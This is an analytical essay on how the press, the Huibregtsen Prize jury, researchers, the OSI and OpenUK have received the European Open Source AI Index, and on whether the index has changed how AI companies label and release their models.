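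The finding that six large companies had published nothing is more striking, but it is almost a year old. The duty to publish has applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of older ones have until August 2027. The paper also predates the Commission's enforcement powers, so it can't show whether those companies have complied since. The authors contacted four providers about their summaries, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing. The team accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

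## How the press, policymakers, companies and researchers have responded

### The press

*Nature* covered the founders' 2024 survey on 19 June 2024, two weeks after it came out. *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (Gibney, 2024) covers the survey's 40 text generators but not its six image generators. It reprints the results for six models on five of the 14 features. In that extract, BLOOMZ has five full marks and OLMo has four, although OLMo leads the tracker's last full table by half a point.

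Gibney quoted two outside experts, both favourable. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin and an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, said the study cut through "a lot of the hype and fluff". Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a London non-profit that promotes open technology, called the sliding scale useful and practical.

The companies were more guarded. Google told Gibney that it called its Gemma model "open" rather than "open source" because existing open-source concepts don't always fit AI. Microsoft said it tried to be precise about what it made available, and Meta did not respond. Neither Google nor Microsoft disputed a particular judgement in the replies Gibney reported. The index accepts models marketed under either term, so Google's distinction wouldn't keep Gemma out.

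Developers often customise open-weight models, so Gibney went too far in the article by writing that outside researchers can use these models but can't inspect or customise them. The index lists many customised versions. Tülu, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, ranked 33rd in August 2026, 56 places above Llama 3.1.

In July 2025 the home page of the European Open Source AI Index listed ten pieces of coverage, including Gibney's, without outlets or dates. A Dutch headline quotes somebody calling ChatGPT "the worst choice" for responsible use, and a French one refers to the shadowy side of AI systems presented as open source. "Llama and ChatGPT Are Not Open-Source" is probably from the engineers' association IEEE, since a prize jury later said IEEE had featured the work. The list does not indicate where "There Was Never Such a Thing as 'Open' AI" appeared.

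At least four of the ten listed items are older than the website, which the founders announced in February 2025, so they must refer to the tracker or the papers. They are Gibney's article, *The Open Manifesto 2024*, a July update on the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI (which the OSI approved in October 2024), and *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body. None of the ten titles includes the index's name, so the list is better evidence of interest in the earlier work than in the website. It provides no evidence about coverage after July 2025.

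### Policymakers and the Huibregtsen Prize

Radboud University says that publications by the UN, the UK House of Lords, Deutsche Bank, the Dutch government and others cite the work. It doesn't name the publications or explain how they use the work, though the UN one is presumably *Governing AI for Humanity*. Radboud is the only source for the other three citations, and it has an interest in showing that its researchers are influential. The claim is plausible, but the citations could be anything from the basis of a recommendation to a footnote.

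The project's influence also impressed the jury of the Huibregtsen Prize, a Dutch award for research that combines scientific quality with value to society. The jury nominated the index and five other entries for the 2025 prize, out of 28 submitted by Dutch universities and research institutes. According to the jury's *Juryrapport nominaties Huibregtsenprijs 2025* (2025), nominees must offer a "societal bonus", meaning value or outreach beyond what people would expect of a researcher in that position.

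The jury credited Liesenfeld and Dingemanse with the world's first systematic comparison of how open large language models are. It liked their mix of technical knowledge and sharp analysis of Big Tech's rhetoric, and noted that their 2024 paper had quickly become one of the ten most-read articles in the field. It also praised the relatively young team for working actively on the social impact of its research.

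The jury wrote that the work had soon found a following in policy, and gave two examples. Dingemanse addressed policymakers at a meeting of the UN's advisory board on AI in May 2024, and Liesenfeld gave a keynote that July for OpenUK, which is not a policymaker. These talks show that people close to policy wanted to hear from the founders, but not that anyone changed a rule afterwards.

The index did not win the 2025 Huibregtsenprijs. The jury's *Juryrapport winnaar Huibregtsenprijs 2025* (2025) records a unanimous vote for Han Wösten of Utrecht University, who makes materials from fungal threads. The jury also described the founders' project as topical, innovative and influential on policy worldwide. The claim about policy influence goes further than the evidence for it. The founders studied the EU AI Act more closely than any other law, and its exemption for open models is close to what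 they had warned against. Legislators had passed the Act before the 2024 paper came out, so the paper could hardly have changed it, but the amendments of July 2026 also left the exemption in place.

### Researchers who have used the framework

*MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, adapted the 2024 framework to AI models that generate music. Reusing a framework takes more work than citing it, so it is better evidence of influence.

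They cut the 14 dimensions to 11, mainly by removing those on instruction tuning. Then they asked people in music-technology research to rate the relevance of each dimension and say whether they agreed with its definition of the top mark. They received 110 responses in eight weeks. Source code, training data and weights each had a median relevance of 5 out of 5. Packages and APIs each had a median of 3, and 31% of respondents rejected the API definition outright. The index also leaves packages and APIs out of its filter panel.

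After the survey, Batlle-Roca and colleagues widened the API category to cover any application that musicians could use. They also added categories for how developers evaluate a model and for a web page with sound examples. The final framework has 13 categories. Eight are essential, and the researchers mark them open, partial or closed. The other five are desirable extras that a model either has or lacks.

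Only the essential categories count towards the score, and code, training data and model weights count double. These three make up 6/11 of the total, or about 55%. In the tracker, the five comparable dimensions made up 5/14, or about 36%. MusGO therefore avoids the main drawback of the tracker's equal weighting. The survey is a fairly weak basis for the new weighting, though. As the researchers acknowledge, the respondents were disproportionately male academics in Europe and North America, and working musicians or record companies might have chosen differently.

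The results for music resemble those for text. Of 16 models, 11 had a fully open account of the training procedure, but only Stable Audio Open had fully open training data. Although the paper came out in 2025, it directs readers to the old tracker, not the index.

A German project has cited the new website. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe Soofi S, a base model funded by Germany's economy ministry. They compare it with two standards of openness. The OSI's definition allows developers to describe training data that they can't share. A stricter proposal requires that others be allowed to redistribute every token (small piece of text) the model trains on. For this proposal, they cite a page of definitions on the index's site.

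According to Droste and colleagues, Soofi S meets the first standard but misses the second because of one source, Genios, a commercially licensed collection of 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives. Genios supplied 1.3% of the data for the first training phase. Outsiders can obtain about 99% of the full mixture. Droste and colleagues write that they would rather state this limit than claim more openness than the release supports.

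That is what the index's founders want developers to do. All three technical leads of Soofi S had co-written the paper on Teuken, an earlier German model. In May 2025 the index's team criticised the Teuken project for falling short of its own claims of openness. That criticism may have influenced Soofi S, but Droste and colleagues don't mention it, and they name OLMo and Apertus as their examples of openness. They also kept Genios in the training data and "open-source" in the title. Several of them have an indirect connection to the index because they work at Fraunhofer IAIS, which helps run one of its listed partners.

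In December 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched its own Openness Index. It awards points for weights, pre-training data, post-training data and methodology, based on both access and licence terms. OLMo led with 89, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, and no model reached the maximum. OLMo had also topped the Radboud index's text list in July 2025, so its reputation for openness doesn't depend on one team's choice of criteria. Artificial Analysis does not treat the maximum as an ideal, because competition, safety or the law may justify withholding something. Its launch announcement doesn't mention the Radboud index.

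### A threshold or a scale?

The OSI rejects the idea that open source is a matter of degree. In the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, describes open source as a gate that a system either passes or doesn't. Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have very different licences, but both count as open source because they meet the minimum. His colleague Jordan Maris adds that lawmakers need such a minimum. Governments are writing special provisions for open source AI, and without a clear definition companies can use the term as a marketing buzzword.

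The OSI also defends its decision not to require developers to publish all training data. Patients may agree to let developers train on their records but not publish them. EU copyright law permits some training on protected works without permitting anyone to redistribute them. A very large dataset will also almost inevitably contain some copyrighted text, and the OSI believes a model shouldn't lose its open-source status when somebody finds it.

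The index's founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, argue that a yes-or-no answer about openness hides too much. In the post that launched the index, they urged readers to ask how open a model is, and in what way. A test that required every training token to be redistributable, for example, would fail Soofi S, but it would also fail Mistral's largest model. According to the index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, Mistral has provided no information on its pre-training or fine-tuning data. The test would therefore put a model with 99% of its data available in the same category as one with none.

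Even the OSI describes progress as a matter of degree. In the same report it welcomes "increasing openness" and praises IBM's Granite and DeepSeek R1 for progressively releasing more of their training code and infrastructure. In August 2026 Granite ranked 71st and DeepSeek R1 66th among the index's 123 text entries. A pass-or-fail test would not show that kind of improvement until a model passed.

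For a regulator, however, the OSI has the better argument, because a law needs a cutoff. The index's founders seem to accept this, since the standard that Droste and colleagues take from the index's site is a yes-or-no test, stricter than the OSI's. The two sides also agree that releasing weights alone doesn't make a model open source. Their main disagreement is over whether a developer may keep some training data private and still call the model open source.

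OpenUK agreed with the founders on method in a July 2026 report on the three years since Meta released Llama 2. It called the meaning of open source in AI unresolved and wrote that the OSI's definition "did not gain support". It suggested that measuring openness component by component is probably better, and gave Radboud's work as one of three examples. The remark about the OSI is a bit sweeping, since the Soofi team were using its definition at about the same time.

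OpenUK discloses that it partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, which it calls "open innovation" and never open source. Having backed a partly open model, OpenUK has good reason to prefer grading openness by degree to a pass-or-fail test. But Llama 2 also does poorly when graded by degree, and the index ranked it 103rd of 123. OpenUK considers the model's release one of the most important steps in the history of open AI. Both views can be right, because a release can be hugely influential without disclosing much.

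Many people who run models on their own computers care less about either test. *Open AI in the Wild*, the study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, divides members into purists and pragmatists. Some purists want the code, data and weights needed to rebuild a model, while others think open code for running it is enough. Pragmatists want a model they can use. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone can afford to retrain one. With the weights, users can keep private data on their own machines and avoid updates that change a model without warning.

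The study shows that this view exists and is well thought out, but not how common it is. One researcher coded discussions from the most-commented threads on selected topics. The paper gives the number of threads as 134 in one place and 124 in another. The newest posts are from January 2025, so they can't be reactions to the index's website.

The pragmatists are right about retraining, but open data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Shortly after the Soofi team released its report, outsiders noticed that one of its published datasets contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a difficult science test the team had used to evaluate the model. The score on the hardest part of GPQA had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during that stage of training, too gradually to arouse suspicion. Droste and colleagues confirmed the mistake, withdrew the GPQA results and issued a corrected dataset.

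Dingemanse had described this danger to Gibney two years earlier, saying that passing an exam might be no achievement for a model trained on many examples of the test. The problem would have been much harder to discover with only the weights, so people who never look at training data can still benefit when somebody else does.

### Have companies changed what they do?

The team behind the European Open Source AI Index hopes that its assessments will help people hold providers accountable and let users make informed decisions. Articles, citations and a prize nomination show that people have noticed the work. Evidence that it has made companies more accountable would be a company that released more, or described its models more accurately, because of the index. Proton disputed its entry for Lumo and was still in last place a year later, so it is not an example.

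Dingemanse claimed one success in his August 2025 post on Lumo, writing that "we've gotten model providers like Mistral" to retreat from "open source" to the more precise "open weights". He didn't say when this happened, give examples of Mistral's wording before or after, or explain how the team brought it about.

Mistral may well have changed its language, but so did many others. OpenUK describes a general shift from "open source" to "open weight" over the same three years, and notes that accusations of open-washing against Meta had reached the mainstream press. The founders probably contributed to that shift, since their work was part of the coverage, but it is much harder to show that they influenced Mistral in particular. Dated copies of Mistral's announcements would show whether the wording changed, and correspondence with the company might show why.

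The Decoder still used the old label when Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, in the headline *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model*. The news site chose that wording, so it doesn't contradict Dingemanse's claim about Mistral. But readers of the headline would not have learned the distinction he wanted companies to make.

Better wording would help, but it would not by itself make the products more open. Mistral released the weights of Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but did not disclose the training data.
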